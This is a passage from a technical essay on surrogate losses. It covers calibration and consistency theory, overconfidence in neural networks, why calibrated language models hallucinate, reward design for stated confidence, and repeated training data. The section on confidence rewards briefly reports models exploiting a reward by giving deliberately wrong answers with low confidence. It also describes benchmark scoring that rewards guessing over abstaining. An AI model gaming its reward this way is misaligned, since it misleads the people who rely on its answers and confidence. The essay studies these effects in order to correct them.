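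The bounds are more useful for comparing losses. The bound for mean absolute error, which is one minus the probability of the true label, is linear in the excess loss, while the bound for cross-entropy grows with its square root. But the linear bound is also multiplied by the number of labels. With 1,000 labels and an excess loss of 0.02, it is 20, which is uninformative because the quantity being bounded cannot exceed one. The cross-entropy bound for the same excess loss is 0.2.

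### Targets that natural surrogates miss

Some surrogates fail even when the classifier can be any function. The hinge loss is calibrated for two labels, and Crammer and Singer's well-known extension to more labels replaces the margin with the true label's score minus the highest other score. Take an input whose three possible labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all three scores are equal, every margin is zero and the expected loss is 1. Raising the first score by $u$, up to 1, changes it to

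$$0.4(1-u) + 0.6(1+u) = 1 + 0.2u$$

So favouring the most probable label raises the loss, as does any other departure from equal scores. The minimum is a three-way tie, which doesn't indicate which label is best. Zhong proves that any bound for this loss must allow an excess error of at least one half even when the excess surrogate risk is zero. The same holds for other convex losses built on this margin. For Weston and Watkins's version, which adds up a hinge loss for each wrong label, the figure is one sixth.

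Lee, Lin and Wahba's version of the hinge loss is calibrated, so the hinge itself does not cause the failure. Their version applies the hinge to the scores of the wrong labels and requires all scores to sum to zero. Cross-entropy also avoids the failure, because its minimizer reproduces the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Even Crammer and Singer's loss gives the right answer whenever one label has a probability above one half, so the failure may hardly show on data with mostly clear labels. In experiments by Long and Servedio that Zhong recounts, some losses that were consistent for the model class in use, but not Bayes consistent, did significantly better than a Bayes-consistent one. This is a good reason not to choose a loss solely by its behaviour over all functions.

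In ranking, changing the surrogate's formula does not always restore consistency. A search engine that orders $r$ documents usually learns one score per document by minimizing a convex surrogate, then sorts by score. A common target is pairwise disagreement, which penalizes each pair of documents placed in the wrong order. According to Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan showed in 2010 that several popular surrogates of this kind are not calibrated for pairwise disagreement. They also conjectured that no convex surrogate on $r$ scores would be. Calauzènes and colleagues proved this in 2012 for pairwise disagreement and for mean average precision, a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top.

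Ramaswamy and Agarwal explain such results with the convex calibration dimension, the smallest number of real-valued outputs on which some convex surrogate is calibrated for a given target. For star ratings judged by the distance between the predicted and the true number of stars, one output is enough, because the absolute difference is convex and its minimizer, the median rating, is the best prediction. Other targets need almost as many outputs as there are labels. For pairwise disagreement and mean average precision, the dimension grows at least in proportion to $r^2$. That is plausible for pairwise disagreement, because the best order depends on how often each document should precede each other one, and 100 documents form 4,950 pairs. So an engineer who keeps one score per document cannot fix the problem with a better convex loss. She has to change what the model outputs, give up convexity,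 or choose another target, such as normalized discounted cumulative gain, a ranking measure that has calibrated convex surrogates on $r$ scores.

### Errors that an adversary can cause

A small sticker on a traffic sign can make a network misread it. Researchers who want to prevent such errors use a stricter target, the adversarial 0-1 loss, which counts an error if the classifier mislabels any input within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The usual surrogate takes the highest value of a convex loss over the same neighbourhood. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) proves that no convex margin loss is calibrated for this target.

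The reason can be seen at an input whose label is equally likely to be positive or negative. By convexity, $\tfrac{1}{2}\phi(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(-s) \ge \phi(0)$, so a score of zero minimizes the expected loss. Suppose a classifier gives this input a score of $+0.01$ and a neighbour within $\varepsilon$ a score of $-0.01$. The adversary moves to the neighbour when the true label is positive and stays put when it is negative, so the classifier is always wrong. A classifier that gave the whole neighbourhood the same label would be wrong half the time. Yet the first classifier's logistic loss, taken at the worst point, is only 0.698 nats, about 0.005 above the minimum. Shrinking the two scores brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, but the excess error remains one half.

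An input whose two labels are equally likely is harmless in ordinary classification, but in adversarial classification the surrogate has to push the classifier to commit to one label. Meunier and colleagues do this with a shifted sigmoid, $\phi(m) = 1/(1+e^{m-\tau})$ with $\tau > 0$. With $\tau = 1$, the expected loss at such an input is 0.73 at a score of zero and falls towards 0.5 as the score goes to plus or minus infinity. The loss is calibrated but lacks the convexity that makes surrogates easy to minimize.

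Calibration is also less useful in this setting because the adversarial loss at one input depends on scores at its neighbours, so the best choices for separate inputs may not fit together into one classifier. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, showed that several calibrated surrogates are not consistent, which contradicted a claim published the year before. They also argued that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data. Meunier and colleagues dispute the definition behind that result, which counts a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under that convention, every convex loss fails even without an adversary when both labels are equally likely, because the score that minimizes the loss always counts as an error. Their objection seems right, but convex losses still fail, because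 their own proof against these losses uses the other convention. They were also unable to prove that the shifted losses are consistent.

The negative results do not apply when some classifier makes no adversarial errors. Meunier and colleagues show that every margin loss calibrated in the ordinary sense is then consistent for the adversarial target too. People can usually recognize a slightly altered photograph, so such a classifier may well exist for many image tasks, but training did not come close to finding one in the experiments Zhong reports. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the largest network trained with a new surrogate that has an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound labelled 86.2% of unaltered images correctly and 57.8% under a strong attack. An established method, TRADES, reached 85.3% and 57.1% with the same architecture. The new surrogate's accuracy under attack was therefore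 only 0.7 points higher than that of TRADES, and still about 28 points below its own accuracy on unaltered images.

### Do very large networks count as "all functions"?

Using a large network largely fixes the first failure, which came from restricting the model to one weight. One extra parameter repaired that example, and a large network can approximate almost any function, which is close to what the original theorem assumes. The other failures remain, because Crammer and Singer's loss, the ranking surrogates and the convex adversarial losses all fail even with every function available. With these losses, a larger network only gets closer to the wrong minimum.

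Even where a larger model helps, the guarantee over all functions holds only in a limit. Ramaswamy and Agarwal note that calibration usually leads to consistency when the model class approaches a universal one as the training sample grows. A training run has one network and a fixed set of examples, and a network large enough to fit any labels can reach a low training loss without a low population risk.

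Training also stops before the minimum. Suppose the repaired model $wx + b$ starts with both parameters at zero and is trained by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. The first step makes $w = -0.06$ and $b = 0.03$, which gives a score of $-0.03$ at $x = 1$, so the model errs on 80% of cases even though its class contains a perfect classifier. It still errs on 80% after the second and third steps, and makes no errors after the fourth. This phase is short in such a small problem, but the consistency theorem doesn't limit how long it lasts in a large one. Engineers often don't aim for the minimum anyway. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Zhong kept the version of each network that was most accurate under attack on 1,024 held-out images, so the target influenced the final network through that choice as well as through the surrogate.

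Engineers commonly regularize a network by adding a penalty on large weights, which can change the function that minimizes the training loss, even if the network can represent any function. With $\lambda(w^2 + b^2)$ added to the logistic loss of the repaired model, the minimizer makes no errors as long as $\lambda$ is below about 2.63. Above that value, it errs on 80% of cases again. This is a heavy penalty for a model with two parameters. But the model can represent the perfect classifier at every value of $\lambda$, so a network's ability to represent the right function does not guarantee that minimizing its training loss will find it.

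## What cross-entropy rewards besides accuracy

For the patients of whom 60% have the disease, expected log loss is lowest at a stated probability of 0.6, while the error rate is equally low at every probability above one half. A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if every other probability gives a higher expected value. Log loss is strictly proper for any number of classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) cites the standard result that expected log loss reaches its minimum only when the model reproduces the true conditional distribution. The Brier score (1950), which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also strictly proper. For these patients, a stated probability of $q$ gives an expected Brier score $(q-0.6)^2$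 above the minimum. The 0-1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, because 0.6 is just one of the probabilities that give the lowest error rate.

### A less accurate model with a lower loss

Suppose classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on each of four two-class items. It gets all four right, and its average log loss is $-\ln 0.51 = 0.673$. Classifier B gives the true class 0.99 on three items and 0.40 on the fourth, so it gets only three right. Its average log loss is $(3 \times 0.010 + 0.916)/4 = 0.237$, about a third of A's. The average log loss depends on the product of the four probabilities, which is 0.39 for B and 0.07 for A.

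B could well be more useful than A. If its owner sends every item with a top probability below 0.9 to a person, B labels three items correctly and the person gets the one B would have got wrong. A's probabilities are all the same, so the owner can't use them to choose which items to check.

Now suppose classifier C is like B but gives the true class a probability of only 0.01 on the fourth item. Its accuracy is still 75%, but its log loss is 1.159, much worse than A's. The two losses would be equal if that probability were about 0.07. Log loss on a single item has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1. If the true class gets a probability of 0.0001, the log loss on that item is 9.2 nats, and if it gets zero, the loss is infinite.

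The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions into bins by confidence, the probability the model assigns to the predicted class. The ECE is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

| Classifier | Probability of the true class | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | ECE (ten bins) |
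|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 on all four | 100% | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.99 on three, 0.40 on one | 75% | 0.237 | 0.090 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.99 on three, 0.01 on one | 75% | 1.159 | 0.245 | 0.24 |

A model can have a low ECE without having a low log loss. If half of all items are positive, a model that gives every item a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero and a log loss of 0.693, even if a better model could identify each positive item with certainty. To lower its log loss, the model has to move its probabilities away from 0.5 wherever the input justifies that.

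### Confidence keeps growing after the last training error

Predicting the true probability minimizes the expected cross-entropy over the population, but not necessarily the average over a training set, where each input usually appears once, with one label. Suppose five patients each have a 0.6 probability of a positive label. A network that can tell them apart can lower its training loss by assigning a probability near 1 to whichever label each patient happens to have.

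This process continues even after the training errors are gone. Take a model with score $wx$ and two training examples, a positive one at $x = 1$ and a negative one at $x = -1$. Starting from $w = 0$ with a step size of 1, the first step of gradient descent makes $w = 0.5$. The model then classifies both examples correctly, giving each correct label a probability of 0.62. The training error is now zero, but the log loss, $\ln(1+e^{-w})$, keeps falling as $w$ grows. After 100 steps the model gives each correct label a probability of about 0.99, and after 10,000 steps about 0.9999. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, make the same point about classification networks. A training loss of zero requires a probability of 1 for every correct label, which a network can approach only as the size of its weights goes to infinity.

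In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an average confidence that closely matched its accuracy. The second, a 110-layer residual network, was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They also tracked a 110-layer network during training. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its log loss on test images first fell and then rose. Over the same period its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest test log loss would therefore have produced better probabilities but lower accuracy than stopping at the lowest test error.

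In their experiments, calibration got worse with more layers, with wider layers and with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The researchers did not claim that these changes caused the problem, but the pattern fits the explanation above, because a network with more capacity can fit individual training labels more closely.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and looked at which test images raised the average log loss. The average rose after they cut the learning rate at epoch 150, but only because of the misclassified images, since the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The network was becoming more confident about both groups, which lowered the loss slightly on the correctly classified images and raised it more and more on the misclassified ones, as with classifier C.

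### Remedies for overconfidence

*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues recommended, corrects the probabilities after training. It divides all the network's scores by a single number $T$, chosen to minimize the same cross-entropy loss on examples held out from training. With two classes, a score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.982. Dividing by $T = 2$ lowers the score to 2 and the probability to 0.881. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

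Mukhoti and colleagues changed the training loss instead. The focal loss for an example whose true class has probability $p$ is

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \ln p$$

The extra factor reduces the influence of examples that the network already classifies confidently. With $\gamma = 3$, the gradient at $p = 0.9$ is only 0.4% of the cross-entropy gradient, while at $p = 0.1$ it is 1.3 times as large. In experiments on images and text, networks trained this way were better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy, with little or no loss of accuracy in almost all cases. Stopping cross-entropy training early did not work as well. Choosing the stopping point by calibration error improved calibration but resulted in significantly higher test error.

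The focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. When the true probability is 0.9, the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.65. Its success therefore seems to come from a bias towards low confidence, which offsets the overconfidence a network develops when it fits its training labels. With unlimited data, there would be no overconfidence to offset, and cross-entropy would give better probabilities.

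Later work suggests that much of the conflict between log loss and accuracy comes from the overall scale of the scores. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained a 101-layer network on subsets of ImageNet. Its log loss on held-out images rose steeply during training while its error rate stayed about level. The rise disappeared when they used 10% of the available data to adjust a temperature that rescales the scores throughout training. After this correction, log loss also correlated strongly with error rate across many architectures and training set sizes. They concluded that the networks were mainly becoming too confident, rather than drawing worse boundaries between classes.

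However, a temperature fitted on some data may not suit other data. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) studied a model that returns a probability for each option in a list without writing any text. When they fitted the temperature on held-out items from the training sources, the ECE on the other test items was 0.060, compared with 0.025 when they fitted it on items from every part of the test set.

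Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, questioned cross-entropy's place as the default loss, writing that little theory or evidence supports it. They compared it with a rescaled squared loss and with their own "squentropy", which adds to cross-entropy the average squared score of the wrong classes. Squentropy had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 24 of 34 tasks in language, speech and vision, and the lowest ECE on 26 of 32. Many of the differences were small. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network classified 76.3% of images correctly with squentropy, 76.1% with cross-entropy and 76.2% with the squared loss.

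In their results for handwritten digits, cross-entropy and the squared loss both reached 97.7% accuracy, but the ECE was 1.6% for cross-entropy and 75.0% for the squared loss. Most of that difference arises because the researchers applied the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, to the squared loss's outputs. The squared loss pushes the true class's score towards 1 and the other nine towards 0, and softmax turns those scores into a probability of $e/(e+9) = 0.23$ for the true class. A network with perfect scores would therefore be right every time at 23% confidence. The squared loss is a sound basis for estimating probabilities, but not when one passes its outputs through a function meant for cross-entropy.

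### Why a calibrated language model makes false statements

The next-token loss used to train language models is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the model gives every continuation the probability with which it occurs in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that minimizing this loss leads a model to produce false statements even if its training text contains none.

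Suppose a model has to complete a sentence that gives the birthday of someone it has no information about, and that texts of this kind continue with a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$ nats on the date in the text. One that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats. Cross-entropy therefore favours the first model, although a date sampled from it is wrong 364 times out of 365. The first model's probabilities accurately reflect its lack of information, but the sentence it outputs looks the same as one giving a date that appeared a thousand times in its training data.

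Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing the production of statements with a classification task. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Half of the test items are statements from the training distribution, and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, which labels a statement valid if its probability exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ for the error rate of this classifier. The share of errors among the statements the model generates then satisfies

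$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong almost half the time, and nearly every statement the model generates about them is an error. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. If that total were too high or too low, scaling the probabilities of all those statements by a common factor would lower the cross-entropy. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor has size $\delta$, so a model at a minimum of the loss has $\delta = 0$, provided that it can make this adjustment.

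For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of 100 million training examples are of this kind, and there are 364 wrong dates per person, the exact lower bound is about 18% minus $\delta$, and it holds with probability at least 99%.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is anything the distribution of documents can produce, whether or not it is true. The 2025 version allows any set of errors but assumes that the training text contains none of them. The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never errs, but the theorem implies that it cannot be calibrated to the training text,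 so training with cross-entropy would not lead to it.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train language models further to be useful and test the results. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how these tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so guessing always does at least as well on average.

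They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $q > t$. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

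The same rule can cause problems as a training reward, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. At a target of 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that questions with high targets can dominate the gradient and destabilize training. Multiplying all three rewards by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The model should still answer exactly when $q > t$, but no penalty now exceeds 1. Two rewards can therefore have the same optimal behaviour but differ in whether training reaches it.

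### Rewards for stated confidence

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers often uses the right-or-wrong mark directly as the reward. In an October 2026 derivation, Gan and colleagues show that such a reward trains the answer but not the probability. For the patients, a model that answers "yes" with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This rises until $p = 1$, so the reward does not keep the probability at 0.6. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident.

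Both papers describe the same correction, which is to subtract from the reward the probability that the model gave to the sampled answer. At $p = 0.9$, "yes" then earns $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$ on average and "no" earns $0.4 - 0.1 = +0.3$, so training lowers $p$. At $p = 0.6$ both earn zero, and the expected update vanishes. In general, with $d_k$ as the outcome for option $k$, the expected update is

$$\sum_k (d_k - p_k)\nabla p_k = -\nabla\, \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - d_k)^2$$

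which is a step down half the Brier score. (Gan and colleagues' version also has a constant factor just below one, because they subtract the average reward of the sampled answers.)

The updates in this training improve the Brier score, which the program never computes. They do not maximize the program's average reward. For the patients, that average is $(0.6-p)(2p-1)$, which is highest at $p = 0.55$. Training goes to 0.6 instead because the program treats each reward as a fixed number, even though changing $p$ also changes the reward.

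Gan and colleagues tested this on 10,027 decisions. The model trained with the corrected reward, after a short supervised phase, was 71.7% accurate with an ECE of 0.076. A model trained entirely on cross-entropy plus the Brier score was 72.0% accurate with an ECE of 0.093. However, the first model gave a firm answer to 21.6% of the questions that lacked the necessary evidence, compared with 17.5% for the second. The comparison shows that the corrected reward works, but not how much overconfidence a plain right-or-wrong reward would have caused.

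Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, worked with models that write out their reasoning, then an answer and a numerical confidence $q$. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of $q$. One might worry that a model could do well by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of zero, since that would be perfectly calibrated. But if an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model states $q = p$, the expected reward is

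$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which increases with $p$, so the most probable answer is always the best one to give.

Log loss in place of the Brier score would not have this property. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. The wrong answer would therefore earn more whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The steep penalties of log loss don't cause this problem in ordinary classification, where the model does not choose which event it predicts.

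The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the answer would often be uncertain. They then tested the model on held-out HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
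|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Right-or-wrong reward minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Damani and colleagues state that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but here it did so only on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, it reduced the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. The right-or-wrong reward never trained the model to state its confidence, so it is fairer to compare the new reward with the separate classifier. The new reward has only a small advantage in ECE over the classifier, but it doesn't require a second large model. Its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

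Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that a model could exploit by giving a wrong answer with low confidence, but they did not clearly observe this behavior. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do exploit such rewards on practical datasets. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) separates answering from estimating confidence. It trains the confidence value by regression and rewards the answer text for correctness and format, so a model cannot raise its answer's score by making its confidence easier to get right.

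### A by-product or part of what people want?

On one reading, cross-entropy's reward for correct probabilities is a by-product. Engineers wanted a low error rate, needed a loss with a usable gradient, and chose one that also happens to be minimized by the correct probabilities. The results of Hui and colleagues support this reading, since losses that treat the scores quite differently reach similar accuracy. So does the habit of choosing the network with the lowest test error regardless of its log loss.

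Alternatively, accuracy may have been too narrow a target. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network can't confidently predict whether there is a pedestrian ahead. Log loss is closer to what the designers of such a car want than the error rate it supposedly stands in for. The work on temperature scaling and calibrated rewards also suggests that many people want good probabilities, since they put effort into restoring them even when accuracy doesn't improve.

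The second reading seems right wherever someone acts on the probabilities, but it does not justify everything that cross-entropy rewards. The training loss favours a network that becomes certain of labels that are really 60:40, but the population log loss penalizes that certainty, and nobody who wants correct probabilities wants it. In the birthday example, by contrast, the model's probabilities are right, and people would still prefer the answer "I don't know".

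Correct probabilities minimize the Brier score as well as cross-entropy, so wanting them is not a reason to prefer cross-entropy either. Away from the minimum, the two scores can penalize the same mistake very differently. Classifier C's log loss is 72% higher than A's, but its Brier score is only 2% higher. Both scores are proper, so someone choosing between A and C has to decide how much one confident error matters.

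## Training examples, the population and the conditions of use

Training averages the chosen loss over the available examples. The consistency theorems concern the population those examples came from, and the finished model may be used on inputs from a third distribution. A model can therefore fall short even when its loss is exactly the quantity its designer cares about.

### Four parts of a shortfall

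Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a model's excess risk into three parts. Write $f^*$ for the best of all functions, $f_F^*$ for the best one in the model class, $f_n$ for the member of the class with the lowest empirical risk on $n$ examples, and $\tilde f$ for the model that training actually returns. Then

$$R(\tilde f) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_F^*) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_F^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

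Bottou and Bousquet average each part over possible training sets and use one distribution throughout. If users' inputs come from a different distribution, with risk $R'$, there is a fourth part, the shift term $R'(\tilde f) - R(\tilde f)$.

For example, half of a clinic's patients have a 0.9 probability of having a disease and the other half have a 0.3 probability, so 60% are ill. A model that doesn't use test results gives every patient the same probability. It is trained on a sample of ten patients, seven of whom are ill. Gradient descent moves the predicted probability from 0.5 toward 0.7, and the engineer stops training at 0.65. A second clinic, where 40% of patients are ill, then adopts the model.

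| Part | Comparison | Log loss added (nats) | With unlimited data from the first clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 0.6 for everyone, against the true probabilities | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Estimation | 0.7 against 0.6 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Optimization | 0.65 against 0.7 | −0.017 | 0, if training runs to the minimum |
| Shift | 0.65 at the second clinic, against the first | 0.124 | 0.081 |

More data from the same source removes only the estimation error. For a single probability this error is typically about $1/(2n)$ nats, so a thousand patients would reduce it to about 0.0005. The approximation error stays until the engineer uses a richer model, which usually raises the estimation error. The shift term changes a little as the model changes, but only data or knowledge from the second clinic can remove it. Similarly, if a simulator introduces a bias, as Woodworth and colleagues warn it can,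 more simulated examples do not remove it.

More data can even increase the optimization error when computing time is limited, because a larger training set leaves less time to reach the minimum. All four parts are measured in the training loss. When the target is the error rate, Mahdavi and colleagues add the error of converting the training loss into the error rate, which the $\psi$ bound controls.

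The optimization error in the table is negative because the engineer stopped at 0.65, which happens to be closer to the true 0.6 than 0.7, where the empirical risk is lowest.

### When training follows the population gradient

People often describe training as the minimization of empirical risk, but this is not accurate when the program uses each example only once. Suppose the current parameters are $w_t$ and the next example $(x,y)$ is a fresh, independent draw from the population. Then

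$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \ell(f_{w_t}(x), y) \mid w_t\right] = \nabla R(w_t)$$

On the first pass through the data, the example used at each step cannot have influenced $w_t$, so the expected step follows the negative gradient of the population risk. On a second pass, $w_t$ already depends on the examples, and if the program draws at random from all $n$ of them, the expected gradient is $\nabla R_S(w_t)$, the gradient of the empirical risk.

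In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones and found that standard networks could still fit them perfectly. With ten equally likely labels, any classifier is wrong on 90% of new images on average, so zero training error on its own proves nothing about error on the population. Fitting random labels requires repeated passes over the same examples. In a single pass, the expected loss on the next label can never be below $\ln 10 = 2.303$ nats, because the label is independent of everything the network has processed. Only a run with many passes lowers the empirical risk, which approaches zero even though the code and the loss function are the same as in the single-pass run.

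Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that the change after the first pass can be sharp. For convex losses with bounded slopes, one pass with a step size of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ brings the excess population risk down to order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the best possible rate. On some problems, though, the same pass leaves the empirical risk above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

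A second pass can undo this. From the end of the second pass onward, after $T$ steps of size $\gamma$, the worst-case excess population risk is of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma T} + \gamma\sqrt{T}$$

With $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $T = 2n$, the second term is about 1.4 for every $n$, so the guarantee is lost. A smaller step size helps. The best choice is of order $T^{-3/4}$, which gives an excess of order $T^{-1/4}$, but it takes about $n$ passes to bring the excess back to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof builds a loss with a spurious minimum, where the loss is low on the training examples but not on the population, and adds a term that steers the parameters there after the first full pass through the sample. The construction uses hundreds of parameters per example and a loss with corners, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the smooth case open. The theorem therefore shows that repeating examples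 can do this much harm, but we need experiments to learn its usual effect.

### Repeated images

*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) reports little damage from repeating training examples. The experiments compare a "Real World", where a network trains on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, with an "Ideal World", where the same network takes the same number of steps on 5 million different images. No natural dataset was large enough, so the researchers sampled synthetic images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. They compared soft-error (one minus the probability the network gives the correct label) and stopped both runs once the Real World training error fell to 1%.

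For 500 randomly chosen architectures, the two runs often ended within 3% of each other on test images. The comparison helps explain why some networks generalize better. A convolutional network and a fully connected one that could represent all the same functions both reached almost zero training error on the 50,000 images, but the convolutional one did much better on test images. It also lowered the population loss faster in the Ideal World. How well these networks learned from repeated images depended mostly on how quickly they would have learned from fresh ones.

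The agreement between repeated and one-pass training holds for soft-error and, less closely, for the error rate. It doesn't hold for test cross-entropy, the loss used in training, which diverged drastically because of the same growth in confidence that Guo and colleagues and Mukhoti and colleagues observed. Repeated training can therefore match one-pass training on the target but differ from it on the surrogate. For example, a network that gives a probability of 0.99 to one of ten labels chosen at random and a network that gives 0.1 to each label both have a soft-error of 90%, but their log losses are about 6.1 and 2.3 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues also found larger gaps with small samples and without data augmentation (random crops and flips that make each repeat a little different), and showed that the gap can be large even in linear regression.

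### Repeated text

Language models used to be the standard example of one-pass training, but this is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Developers who run out of new text have to train on the same text more than once.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost by training each model size both on repeated text and on fresh text. If a run makes $D$ token updates on $U$ unique tokens, and a single pass over $U_{eq}$ fresh tokens would have reached the same held-out loss, the average value of a repeated token is

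$$\frac{U_{eq} - U}{D - U}$$

The value of repeated text is 1 if it is as good as new text and 0 if it is worthless. In the second epoch, the value was between 0.87 and 1.02. The average fell to one half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher held-out loss, despite using more computation.

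For a model with $N$ parameters trained for $R$ epochs on $U$ unique tokens, the extra loss relative to fresh text was about $0.0203\,z^{1.07}$ bits per byte, where $z = (R-1)N/U$. A model with 300 million parameters and 1.5 billion unique tokens would have an extra loss of about 0.012 bits per byte after four epochs and 0.066 after sixteen. When Chai and Xiong repeated each part of the corpus several times in a row before moving on, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though each part appeared as many times as before. Both orders have the same empirical risk, so the empirical risk alone does not determine what training will produce.

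*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring the difference between new and repeated tokens can produce a worse model from a larger compute budget. The Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for predicting loss from model size and token count, treats every token as new. For 500 million unique tokens and a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, it gives 390 million parameters and 8 epochs, and the resulting model had a perplexity (the exponential of the average held-out loss, so lower is better) of 18.95. For twice the budget, it gives 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the perplexity rose to 20.44. A formula with a penalty for repetition gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs for the larger budget, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 17.73.

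*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) models the same turning point as the sum of two power laws, one for the falling training loss and one for the growing train–test gap. However, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that repeating data works better than adding more when developers fine-tune a model on long worked reasoning.

### Equal held-out scores, different behaviour

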